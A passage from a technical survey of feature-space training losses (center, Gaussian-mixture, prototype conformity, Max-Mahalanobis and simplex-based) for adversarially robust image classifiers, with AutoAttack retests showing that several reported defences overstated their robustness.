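This is a softmax in which each logit is minus half the squared distance from the feature vector to a class mean. The means replace the weight vectors of the last layer, so the network also uses the class centres to classify.

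Wan and colleagues add a margin by multiplying the true class's $d_y$ by $1 + \alpha$ during training. If a feature lies 6 units from its own class mean and 8 from the nearest other mean, $d_y$ is 18 and the other class's value is 32, so the network classifies the image correctly with almost no loss. With α = 1, $d_y$ is doubled to 36, the image appears to belong to the other class, and the loss rises to about 4. To satisfy the margin, a feature's distance from its own mean must be less than $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha}$ times its distance from any other mean. This factor is 0.71 for α = 1, which they used for MNIST, and 0.88 for α = 0.3, which they used for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they lowered α to 0.01, which leaves almost no margin, because a large margin is harder to satisfy with many classes.

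Even with a margin, the classification loss depends only on relative distances. Take two means at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and a feature at (0, 30). The two values of $d$ are 450 and 500, so the network assigns the first class a probability of practically 1. Yet the feature is 30 units from that class's mean, when 99% of a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 lies within about 3 units in two dimensions. Wan and colleagues therefore add a likelihood term, which penalises features that are improbable under the Gaussian of their own class. The full loss for one image is

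$$L = -\log\frac{e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}}{e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-d_k}} + \lambda\, d_y$$

The last term is the center loss again. With λ = 0.1, it matters mainly once the network classifies an image confidently and the first term has almost no gradient. On MNIST, with 100-dimensional features, the error rate was 0.68% with softmax, 0.47% with softmax and the center loss, and 0.39% with the Gaussian-mixture loss.

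The likelihood term is also useful after training, because $-d_y$ measures how typical an input's feature is of class $y$. A system can refuse to classify an input that is not typical even of its predicted class. It can also check whether a training image fits its supplied label, an idea that *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (2020) applies to poisoned data.

Wan and colleagues show that several adversarial examples from a one-step attack on MNIST have extremely low likelihood. But a one-step attack is designed only to change the predicted class, and its outputs may lie anywhere in feature space. An attacker who knows about the likelihood score can use the feature-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues describe to make an image whose features would be typical of the wrong class.

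A later version of the loss changes the likelihood term. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, replace the distance to the feature's own mean with the average squared distance to all the means:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f - \mu_k\|^2$$

They derive this as a bound on the feature's likelihood under the whole mixture. Maximising that likelihood directly has a trivial solution in which the features either collapse to zero or grow without limit. The new term keeps both features and means from growing, and they argue that at the optimum every pair of means is equally far apart. However, the term is smallest when a feature lies at the average of all the means, so it no longer pulls the feature specifically towards its own class.

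### The prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues, whose hypothesis was that adversarial examples exist mainly because classes lie too close together, designed a loss that acts on both compactness and separation. They call the learned centres prototypes. For $K$ classes, the prototype conformity loss of one image is

$$L_{PC} = \|f - \mu_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - \mu_j\| + \|\mu_y - \mu_j\|\Big)$$

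The first term pulls the feature towards its own centre. The terms in the sum push both the feature and its own centre away from the other centres. If a feature is 2 units from its own centre and on average 10 from the others, and its own centre is on average 11 from the others, the loss is 2 − 10 − 11 = −19.

This loss has no margin beyond which it stops pushing classes apart. If the network doubles every feature and every centre, the loss in the example falls to −38, although the relative positions have not changed and an attack is no harder. Averaging over the other classes also weakens the push away from the nearest other class, which an attacker is most likely to reach. On CIFAR-10, that class gets only one ninth of the weight in the average.

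Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several depths of the network. At each chosen layer, a small side branch with its own centres reduces the layer's output to a shorter vector. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-110 with cross-entropy for 200 passes through the data, then for 300 more with the new loss added. Accuracy under PGD rose with each added layer, from 0.01% without the loss to 13.56% with it on the last feature layer, 20.70% on the last two and 27.23% on the last three. Applying the loss only to the first layer did not improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy from 90.80% to 74.30%.

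Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7% at ε = 0.03. At ε = 0.02, the reported accuracy was 58.5%, ten points above the 48.5% listed for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90.45% to 91.89%, which is unusual for adversarial training.

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking and concluded that the defence did not obscure its gradients. Iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than a one-step attack, white-box attacks lowered it more than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the allowed change to the input grew. An attack on the full training loss, including the centres, lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09% without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.75% with it.

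### What AutoAttack left

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published ResNet-110 at ε = 8/255. They list its reported robust accuracy as 32.32%, which lies between the paper's PGD results without and with adversarial training, and do not state which kind of model they tested. Clean accuracy was 89.16%. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left, in per cent, and for comparison the results for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network:

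| Attack | Prototype conformity loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Improved PGD on cross-entropy | 8.16 | 44.75 |
| Attack on the logit ratio | 1.13 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 | 53.10 |
| All four together | 0.28 | 44.04 |

Only 28 of the 10,000 test images survived all four attacks.

Square Attack alone would have supported the original claim, since it left slightly more accuracy than the 32.32% reported. It was too weak within its limit of 5,000 queries per image, although many people would treat it as a good check for gradient masking because it uses no gradients. With the improved PGD alone, the defence would have looked poor but still able to protect one image in twelve. For the adversarially trained network, by contrast, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

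The settings of PGD explain much of the gap. Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of size ε/10, so a colour value could move from the original to the limit only if every step went the same way. Croce and Hein also ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy under this attack was 17.04% with steps of ε/10, 13.79% with steps of ε/4, and 4.39% with steps of 2ε. On most other networks, the largest step gave the weakest attack. Croce and Hein suggest that defences of this kind make the loss surface unsuitable for following gradients, so an attack with huge steps does better because it acts more like an informed random search.

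Changing the loss that PGD maximises would not have exposed the problem. With steps of ε/10, PGD left 18.27% accuracy with the C&W loss and 22.16% with the untargeted logit ratio, both higher than with cross-entropy. For hypersphere embedding, by contrast, the choice of loss accounted for most of the apparent gain. Targeting particular wrong classes did strengthen the attack. The improved PGD on the logit ratio left about 4.5% accuracy without a target and 1.13% when it tried nine wrong classes in turn.

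### Learned centres in recent adversarial training

Later methods use learned centres to supplement adversarial training. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) present one such method, Adv-DPNP (Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. It responds to two weaknesses they see in the prototype conformity loss and in a 2022 method by Mygdalis and Pitas, which uses hyperspherical class prototypes to confine each class's features to a sphere-shaped region. Both earlier methods store the centres separately from the classifier's weight vectors, so a class's centre and its weight vector can point in different directions. Both also let attacked images move the centres, much as Pang and colleagues argued that attacked images move the weight vectors.

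Adv-DPNP uses one vector $\mu_j$ per class as both centre and weight vector. All these vectors have the same length $R$, which is 40 in the experiments, so the centres lie on a sphere. The logit for class $j$ is

$$z_j = \frac{\mu_j \cdot f}{R} = \|f\|\cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the feature and the centre. Unlike hypersphere embedding, the method leaves the length of the features free. The training loss has four parts:

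- Cross-entropy on both the clean and the attacked version of each image.
- The center loss on both versions, with a weight of 0.1 on CIFAR-10.
- A term that pushes each centre away from its nearest rival. It adds up the square roots of the differences in each coordinate, and because a square root rises most steeply near zero, the push is strongest between centres that are close.
- A penalty, similar to the one in TRADES, on differences between the class probabilities for the clean and attacked versions.

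Clean images update both the network and the centres. For attacked images, training holds the centres fixed and updates only the layers that compute the features, which moves the attacked features towards centres learned from clean data. In the published algorithm, however, attacked images also affect the centres, because the terms that update the centres include the TRADES-like penalty, which depends on attacked images.

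Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of several methods at ε = 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent and the average angle between each class's centre and the nearest other centre. For the other methods, the weight vectors serve as centres.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Angle to nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.39 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2° |
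| Adversarial training | 83.78 | 52.75 | 48.20 | 73.9° |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 50.77 | 47.29 | 83.4° |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 53.18 | 49.00 | 80.3° |
| MART | 79.60 | 51.94 | 48.18 | 70.7° |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 53.68 | 49.18 | 95.3° |

Adv-DPNP beats TRADES by 0.18 points under AutoAttack, or 18 test images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage is in clean accuracy, which is 3.25 points higher than that of TRADES and 0.85 points higher than that of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it has the best clean accuracy among the robust models (59.77%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack (25.39%) is slightly below that of hypersphere embedding (25.73%) and MART (25.61%).

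These figures were measured with much better attacks than those for the prototype conformity loss. Switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 4.50 points for Adv-DPNP and 4.55 for plain adversarial training, so there is no sign that the centres mask Adv-DPNP's gradients. Its accuracy was still 52.45% under 500-step PGD and 52.79% under PGD with 20 random starts. The adaptive attack, which ran PGD on the method's own training loss, adds little to this evidence because it left accuracy at 53.39%, four points higher than AutoAttack did.

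It is harder to tell how much the centres contribute, because the comparison includes no version of Adv-DPNP without them. The method also trains on clean images and uses the penalty from TRADES, and either could account for part of the gain over plain adversarial training. The angles in the table are not closely related to robustness, since the ordinary network's weight vectors are farther apart than those of the adversarially trained network, yet the ordinary network has no robustness.

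Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided the variation of features within classes by the variation between them. A lower ratio means tighter and better-separated classes. The ordinary network had the lowest ratio on clean images, 0.029, but the highest under PGD, 0.597. Adv-DPNP's ratio rose only from 0.059 to 0.084, while that of plain adversarial training rose from 0.082 to 0.161. Adv-DPNP's ratio under PGD was thus about half that of plain adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only one percentage point higher.

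The centres in Adv-DPNP could not be pushed much farther apart. The smallest angle between any two of ten vectors can be at most 96.4°, which happens when they form a simplex, and in Adv-DPNP it is 94.5°. On CIFAR-100, the maximum is 90.6° and the smallest angle in Adv-DPNP is 89.5°.

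## Losses with class centres fixed in advance

Class centres can be chosen before training and kept fixed. The designer can place them as far apart as geometry allows, so training only has to bring each feature close to the centre of its class. Learned centres move during training, so the loss has to keep the classes apart as well as make them compact. The center loss cannot do both and only works alongside cross-entropy. Two retests in 2020 found almost no robustness in a 2019 defence with fixed centres, which had seemed to give substantial robustness without adversarial training.

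### The simplex arrangement

Suppose there are $L$ classes and every centre $\mu_i$ has length $C$. The aim is to put the closest two centres as far apart as possible. The squared length of the sum of the centres cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i \mu_i\Big\|^2 = LC^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mu_i \cdot \mu_j$$

The last sum has $L(L-1)$ terms, so their average is at least $-C^2/(L-1)$, and so is the largest of them. The squared distance between two centres is $2C^2 - 2\mu_i \cdot \mu_j$. The closest two can therefore be no farther apart than

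$$C\sqrt{\frac{2L}{L-1}}$$

The centres reach this limit only if every pair has the same inner product, $-C^2/(L-1)$, which is known as the simplex arrangement. Two centres lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes and $C = 10$, every pair of centres is 14.9 apart, at an angle of 96.4°. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) proves that this arrangement is optimal and bases a defence on it. *POUR* (2025) proves that it is unique, apart from rotated or mirrored copies.

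The features need at least $L - 1$ dimensions, which is practical with ten or a hundred classes but rules out a face recogniser with a million people. Pang, Du and Zhu build the centres one at a time. The first is (1, 0, 0, …). For each later centre, they choose the coordinates in order so that its inner product with every earlier centre is $-1/(L-1)$, then use one more coordinate to bring its length to 1. For three classes this gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Finally, they multiply each centre by $C$.

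*Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) gives a formula that does the same in one step:

$$M = C\sqrt{\frac{L}{L-1}}\;U\Big(I - \frac{1}{L}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)$$

The columns of $M$ are the centres. The bracket subtracts the average of $L$ perpendicular unit vectors from each of them, the square root scales the results back to length 1, and $U$ rotates them into the feature space. Subtracting the average adds little distance between centres when there are many classes. Perpendicular centres of length 10 are 14.1 apart, and the simplex increases this by 5% for ten classes and by 0.5% for a hundred.

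*Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that networks whose later layers were fixed to simplex arrangements reached the same accuracy as unmodified networks.

### The Max-Mahalanobis losses

Pang, Du and Zhu start from a classifier whose inputs form one round Gaussian cloud per class, each with variance 1. If two classes are equally common and their means are Δ apart, the average distance from an example to the boundary between them is very close to Δ/2 when Δ is large. They measure the classifier's robustness by the smallest of these average distances over all pairs of classes. The simplex maximises this measure, giving 7.45 for ten classes and $C = 10$. The method is named after the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of a cloud and here equals the ordinary distance.

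Images do not form round clouds, so a network must first turn them into features that do. The theorem then applies only to the features. Like the geometric argument of Mustafa and colleagues, it does not limit how far a small change to an image can move its features. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) combines a simplex with adversarial training, and its robustness proof assumes both such a limit and well-separated class vectors.

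The 2018 loss uses the same softmax over distances as the Gaussian-mixture loss, but with fixed centres and no margin:

$$-\log\frac{e^{-\|z-\mu_y\|^2/2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|z-\mu_k\|^2/2}} = -\log\frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_y}}{\sum_k e^{z\cdot\mu_k}}$$

where $z$ is the feature and $y$ the true class. The two sides are equal because all centres have the same length. The right-hand side is ordinary cross-entropy with frozen weight vectors, so a network can still lower it by lengthening its features, and nothing forces a class to be compact.

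Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore dropped the softmax. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|^2$$

This loss is the center loss with the centres frozen, and it no longer needs cross-entropy to prevent collapse. If every image had the same feature, the loss would be lowest with that feature at the origin, where it is still 50 for $C = 10$. After training, the network assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest to the image's feature.

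The simplex places every pair of class centres equally far apart, although a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. For datasets with many related classes, Pang and colleagues suggest arranging the centres as a tree. CIFAR-100 would have 20 widely spaced groups, each with five centres close together. They left testing this to future work.

### The density argument

The case for dropping the softmax rests on how densely each loss packs the features, meaning the number of training features per unit of volume. Under the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, the features of class $y$ with a loss near $\ell$ lie in a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{2\ell}$ around the centre. Pang and colleagues derive the density there as

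$$\text{density} \propto \frac{N_y\,p_y(\ell)}{\ell^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_y$ is the number of training images in the class, $p_y(\ell)$ describes how many of them have a loss near $\ell$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. (The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, because a shell of fixed loss width gets thinner as its radius grows, but this hardly matters in high dimensions.) The density rises steeply as training lowers the loss. In 100 dimensions, halving every feature's distance from the centre shrinks the volume they occupy by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

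A softmax loss depends mainly on the difference between the true logit and the highest wrong one. With an ordinary last layer, features with the same difference lie on an unbounded flat surface, so the loss does not control how far they spread along it. If the classes have different variances, as the Gaussian-mixture loss allows, the surfaces become spheres. For some pairs of classes, the sphere's radius grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so training pushes features to spread out. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation layers stop this in practice. Their analysis leaves out the likelihood term of the Gaussian-mixture loss, which pulls features back towards their own mean.

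They also count how many images each region contains. A softmax loss splits a class according to which wrong class scores highest, so ImageNet's 1.3 million training images average fewer than two for each pair of true and wrong classes. Their loss keeps the roughly 1,300 images of a class together. The difference in counts comes partly from how the regions are defined, since splitting a class also splits the volume that its features occupy.

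The link from density to robustness is weaker. Pang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others that robust classifiers can need far more training data than ordinary ones. They reason that, without new images, packing the existing features together at least gives each one many neighbours. But this adds no information about altered images, whose features may lie far from the dense region.

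### Results under PGD

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, whereas a targeted one aims at a single given class. For their own loss they used attacks adapted to it. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training loss | Clean images | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps | Targeted, 50 steps |
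|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 |
| Center loss | 92.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | ≤ 1 |
| Gaussian-mixture loss | 92.5 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Softmax with simplex centres (2018) | 92.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss, random centres | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss, simplex centres | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 69.4 |
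| Adversarial training, Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 81.8 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 70.1 |

The new loss kept 24.8% accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. A deeper ResNet-110 reached 31.4%. Taken at face value, the results suggest that compactness mattered more than optimal separation. With simplex centres, replacing the softmax with the squared distance raised accuracy by 15.1 points, while replacing random centres with the simplex raised it by 6.4 points. Random centres are already fairly well separated, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

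Some of the paper's other results already gave reason for doubt. At 16/255, the untargeted attack left 17.5% accuracy and the targeted attack only 13.4%. An attack that may end in any wrong class should do at least as well as one restricted to a single class, so the untargeted attack was missing adversarial examples. The C&W attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, needed an average Euclidean distance of only 0.17, compared with 0.07 for ordinary training and 0.63 to 0.68 for adversarial training. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. The small C&W distance suggests that the PGD results overstated the model's robustness, but it does not prove this, because a C&W change may exceed 8/255 in a few pixels.

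Pang and colleagues cited results from the black-box SPSA attack as evidence against gradient masking. As they increased the number of random changes used to estimate each gradient from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% left by 10-step PGD. However, both attacks were raising the same loss, so their agreement suggests that PGD's gradients were accurate but is little evidence of whether raising that loss is a good way to fool the network.

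### Aiming at each rival centre

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence for their 2020 retests partly because it strengthened the 2018 version. They first looked at the logits, which the defence computes from the distances to the centres. The largest logit was usually near 0 and all the others near −200. These values fit the geometry of the simplex, where a feature at its own class centre has a squared distance of 0 from that centre and 222 from every other.

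With such logits, each wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, so the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant partly fixes this, and in the retest it lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the loss their attack optimised did not suit the defence.

They then ignored the logits and attacked the rule by which the network classifies. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, they altered the image to minimise

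$$\|z - \mu_i\|^2$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the feature points straight from the rival centre to the feature, so each step of the attack pushes the feature towards that centre. The gradient stays nonzero until the feature reaches it. With ε = 0.031, the attack cut accuracy to below 0.5%.

The published paper contains adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence had not been analysed under them. These attacks have two weaknesses. The untargeted version raised $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMC}}$ for the true class, which pushes the feature away from its own centre without regard to the others. Suppose a feature starts at its centre, 10 units from the origin. Moving it straight outwards to 20 units from the origin raises the loss to 50, but its own centre is still by far the nearest. Moving it 7.45 units towards a rival centre raises the loss only to 27.8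 but takes it to the boundary between the two classes. The ten centres also span only nine dimensions. If the feature space has more, pushing a feature in any of the remaining directions increases its squared distance from every centre by the same amount, which raises the loss without changing the ranking of the classes.

The targeted version of their attack did move the feature towards a rival centre, using the same loss as the retest. But it tried only one target class for each image, and accuracy was still 26.6%. An attack towards "ship" can fail on an image that the model could easily be made to classify as "cat". The clearest difference between the two attacks is that the retest tried all nine wrong classes, though the number and size of the steps may also have affected the results.

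Pang and colleagues had defined a loss that avoids the first weakness, which is the distance to the nearest rival centre minus the distance to the true centre. They used this loss only in the C&W attack, not in PGD at 8/255.

### AutoAttack results

Croce and Hein tested the ResNet-110 and a model that combined the loss with adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy in per cent that each part of AutoAttack left at 8/255:

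| Attack | Loss alone | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 93.52 | 80.89 |
| Improved PGD on cross-entropy | 89.48 | 57.07 |
| Attack on the logit ratio, nine targets | 0.00 | 43.50 |
| FAB | 0.00 | 44.06 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 49.73 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 43.48 |
| Originally reported | 31.4 | 55.0 |

Without adversarial training, the loss gave no robustness. The attack on cross-entropy barely worked, as expected with logits of 0 and −200. The logit ratio avoids that problem and directly compares the true class with its rivals. Attacking this ratio left only 0.49% accuracy, even without trying each target in turn. Including a rival class in the attack's loss therefore mattered more than trying every rival. Square Attack left slightly more accuracy than the original paper had reported, so a black-box attack would again have seemed to confirm the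 defence.

The adversarially trained model kept 43.48% accuracy, 11.5 points less than reported. It is unclear whether the fixed centres contributed to this remaining accuracy. In the original comparison, the centres raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over adversarial training with cross-entropy, and Croce and Hein did not test the cross-entropy model. The gap between 57.07% and 43.50% shows that cross-entropy attacks still overestimated the model's robustness after adversarial training.

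### Ordinary training also produces a simplex

Networks often reach the simplex arrangement without any special loss. If cross-entropy training continues well after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class move closer to their mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, approach a simplex, and so do the weight vectors. Papyan and others named this neural collapse in 2020, and early work suggested that it helped against adversarial examples.

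Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. Random noise of the same size as the attack barely disturbed the simplex formed by the class means, but PGD moved the features from one corner to another. When they attacked every image of one class to make the network mistake it for the next class, the attack always succeeded. The averages of the attacked features pointed in almost the same directions as the original class means, though their lengths varied.

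Adversarial training also produced a simplex, and this one was stable. The class means of the clean and attacked training images coincided, though the attacked features spread more widely around them. TRADES produced robust networks without a simplex, and their features varied about ten times as much within classes as after adversarial training. A simplex is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Su and colleagues measured these patterns on training images, and the collapse is much less complete on test images.

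### Later methods with fixed targets

At least two later defences also fix the targets and train without adversarial examples. Neither paper reports AutoAttack results or an attack aimed at every rival centre.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, choose the centres by gradient descent instead of the simplex formula. Before training the network, they increase the distances between the centres in an output space with ten dimensions per class. They then train the network to place each image near its class centre. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 classified 92.0% of clean images correctly, 51.3% under 20-step PGD and 48.4% under 100-step PGD. Robustness depended heavily on settings such as the number of output dimensions. After 100 passes through the training data, accuracy under PGD was 48.7% with 100 output dimensions and 38.7% with 200, although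 clean accuracy was almost the same.

Serban and colleagues knew that the Max-Mahalanobis defence had failed. To check for gradient masking, they attacked their network with adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18, which left 72.5% accuracy. White-box PGD reduced accuracy further, so they concluded that the gradients were sound. This is weak evidence, since such transferred examples are usually much less effective than a direct attack. They also present as an advantage that the network kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy when the perturbation size doubled. In the same comparison, the Max-Mahalanobis network had kept about 70%, falling from 24.8% to 17.5%, although its true robustness was close to zero.

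Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, give the network one output per class and place the target for class $i$ at 70 on axis $i$ and 0 on the others. These targets form a simplex around their own average, with every pair 99 apart. Instead of pulling each image to a point, the loss compares the cloud of features for each class in a batch with a round Gaussian of variance 1 around the target. If $m_i$ and $S_i$ are the mean and covariance of the features of class $i$ in the batch, its main part is

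$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log|S_i| - L + \mathrm{tr}(S_i) + \|\mu_i - m_i\|^2$$

The last term moves the average feature to the target. The other terms are lowest when the spread is 1 in every direction, so the loss penalises a class that is too compact as well as one that is too loose. An additional term discourages features in the tails, which are hard to control with a small batch. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding this term raised clean accuracy from 79.33% to 82.97%. With a larger network, the full loss reached 96.19%, compared with 95.78% for cross-entropy.

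Ali and colleagues tested many attacks, but most of the iterative white-box ones ran for only a few steps. PGD ran for five, as did a targeted attack that always aimed at the next class in the list. They report about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD even at ε = 0.04 and above. That is higher than the best score on RobustBench at the smaller limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), so it is hard to believe. Under SPSA, a black-box attack, accuracy was only about 57% at ε = 0.02. The two tests may have used different networks, but a black-box attack that does more damage with half the perturbation is a typical sign of gradient masking.

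Another of their tests used DeepFool, which estimates the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. By this measure, adversarial training made an ordinary ResNet-18 less robust on CIFAR-10, lowering its score from 1.43 to 0.48. This baseline is implausible, so the new loss's score of 2.53 is weak evidence of its robustness.

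## Why well-separated features can still be fooled

The Max-Mahalanobis defence placed its class centres as far apart as geometry allows, yet AutoAttack fooled it on every test image. The separation didn't prevent this because an attacker changes the image, and the network determines how far the feature moves in response. If the network is sensitive enough, a tiny change to the image can move the feature from one class to another, however far apart the classes are.

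### From a gap in features to a change in the image

Take a classifier that gives each image the class of the nearest centre. Let $f$ be the image's feature, $\mu_1$ its own centre and $\mu_2$ a rival centre. If an attack moves the feature by $v$, the difference between the two squared distances becomes

$$\|f+v-\mu_2\|^2 - \|f+v-\mu_1\|^2 = \|f-\mu_2\|^2 - \|f-\mu_1\|^2 - 2v\cdot(\mu_2-\mu_1)$$

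The answer changes once this falls below zero. The shortest move that gets there runs parallel to the line from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ and has length

$$m = \frac{\|f-\mu_2\|^2 - \|f-\mu_1\|^2}{2\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|}$$

The network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that a feature can move per unit of change in the input. A change δ to the image therefore moves the feature by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the answer cannot change as long as

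$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{L}$$

*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound for a constant that holds everywhere. For a single image, the constant only needs to hold for every input within the guaranteed distance. With more than two classes, the rival class with the smallest $m$ determines that distance. The paper uses the rival whose centre is second-nearest to the feature. This is correct when the centres form a simplex, but in other arrangements a more distant centre can have a closer boundary.

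With ten centres of length 10 in a simplex, a feature at its own centre is $m = 7.45$ from the nearest decision boundary. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a Euclidean change of 1.74. To guarantee that no change of that size alters the prediction, $L$, the most the feature can move per unit of input change, must be at most about 4.3. The C&W attack on the Max-Mahalanobis network needed an average change of only 0.17. If a change of that size fooled an image whose feature lay at its centre, the feature moved at least about 44 units per unit of input change.

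### Multiplying every feature by ten

Suppose two class centres lie at 2 and 10 on a line, with the boundary at 6, and an image's feature is at 3. The gap between the feature and the boundary is 3, so an attack that moves the feature by 4, to 7, changes the predicted class. If every feature and centre is multiplied by ten, the boundary is at 60 and the gap grows to 30, but the same change to the image now moves the feature by 40, to 70. Both $m$ and $L$ have grown tenfold, so $m/L$ is unchanged, and the original and scaled classifiers agree on every image, attacked or not.

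In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) prove that an ordinary network can move its features farther from the class boundaries without changing any prediction, just by rescaling some of its weights and constants. If the weights and constants of the layer that produces the features are multiplied by a number α greater than 1, every feature becomes α times as long, even if the layer ends by setting negative values to zero. If the constants of the last layer are also multiplied by α and its weight vectors are left unchanged, every logit becomes α times as large, so the highest one stays the highest. The distance from every feature to every boundary is then α times as large, and so is the distance between any two features of the same class.

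A loss that only rewards wide gaps can therefore fall with α above 1, and one that only rewards compactness can fall with α below 1. The prototype conformity loss can still fall with α above 1. The center loss can fall with α below 1, and the features did shrink in its MNIST plots. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a loss should require both a minimum gap and a maximum spread, because no single α can improve both. Requiring both closes the loophole within feature space but still sets no limit on $L$.

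### What normalisation leaves open

Scaling every feature to length 1 also removes any benefit from enlarging the features, since a feature and ten times that feature end up at the same point. It also limits how far features can be from the decision boundary. On a sphere of radius 1, a feature at its class centre in a ten-class simplex is 0.745 from the boundary. To guarantee that a perturbation of up to 8/255 doesn't change the prediction for that feature, the sensitivity of the normalised feature must be at most 0.43.

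Normalisation does nothing to bring this about. If a small change to the image moves the unnormalised feature by $u$, the normalised feature moves by about

$$\frac{\|u_\perp\|}{\|f\|}$$

where $u_\perp$ is the part of $u$ at right angles to $f$. A margin loss on clean images controls where $f$ points for those images, but not how quickly its direction changes between them. Face recognisers trained with ArcFace have normalised features and an angular margin, yet changes of less than two colour levels out of 255 were usually enough to fool them.

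A network with well-separated features can still be fooled, as an example with one-number inputs shows. Suppose every training cat has the value 0 and every training dog has the value 1. One network uses the input itself as its feature. In another, the feature is 0 for inputs up to 0.01, then rises steeply to 1 at 0.02 and stays there. Both networks give every training cat the feature 0 and every training dog the feature 1, so any loss computed only from the training features is the same for both. The first network calls a cat a dog only after the input changes by 0.5, half the distance between the classes, but the second does so after a change of 0.015.

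### Neural collapse

Ordinary training eventually arranges a network's features in a tight simplex, a pattern called neural collapse. This allows a large-scale test of whether compact, well-separated features are enough to keep a network from being fooled. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed the pattern with three architectures on seven image datasets, after training 480 networks, including runs at different learning rates. As the collapse progressed, the networks behaved increasingly like nearest-centre classifiers, choosing the class whose mean was closest to the input's features.

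Papyan and colleagues also derive the simplex as an optimal design. They model a feature as its class mean, of length at most 1, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. As the noise shrinks, the chance of a wrong answer falls roughly as $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. The simplex gives the largest possible $\beta$, which is $C/(4(C-1))$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes that is 0.278, compared with 0.25 for perpendicular means. But the model adds noise to the feature, not to the image, so it doesn't account for how sensitive the network's features are to changes in the image.

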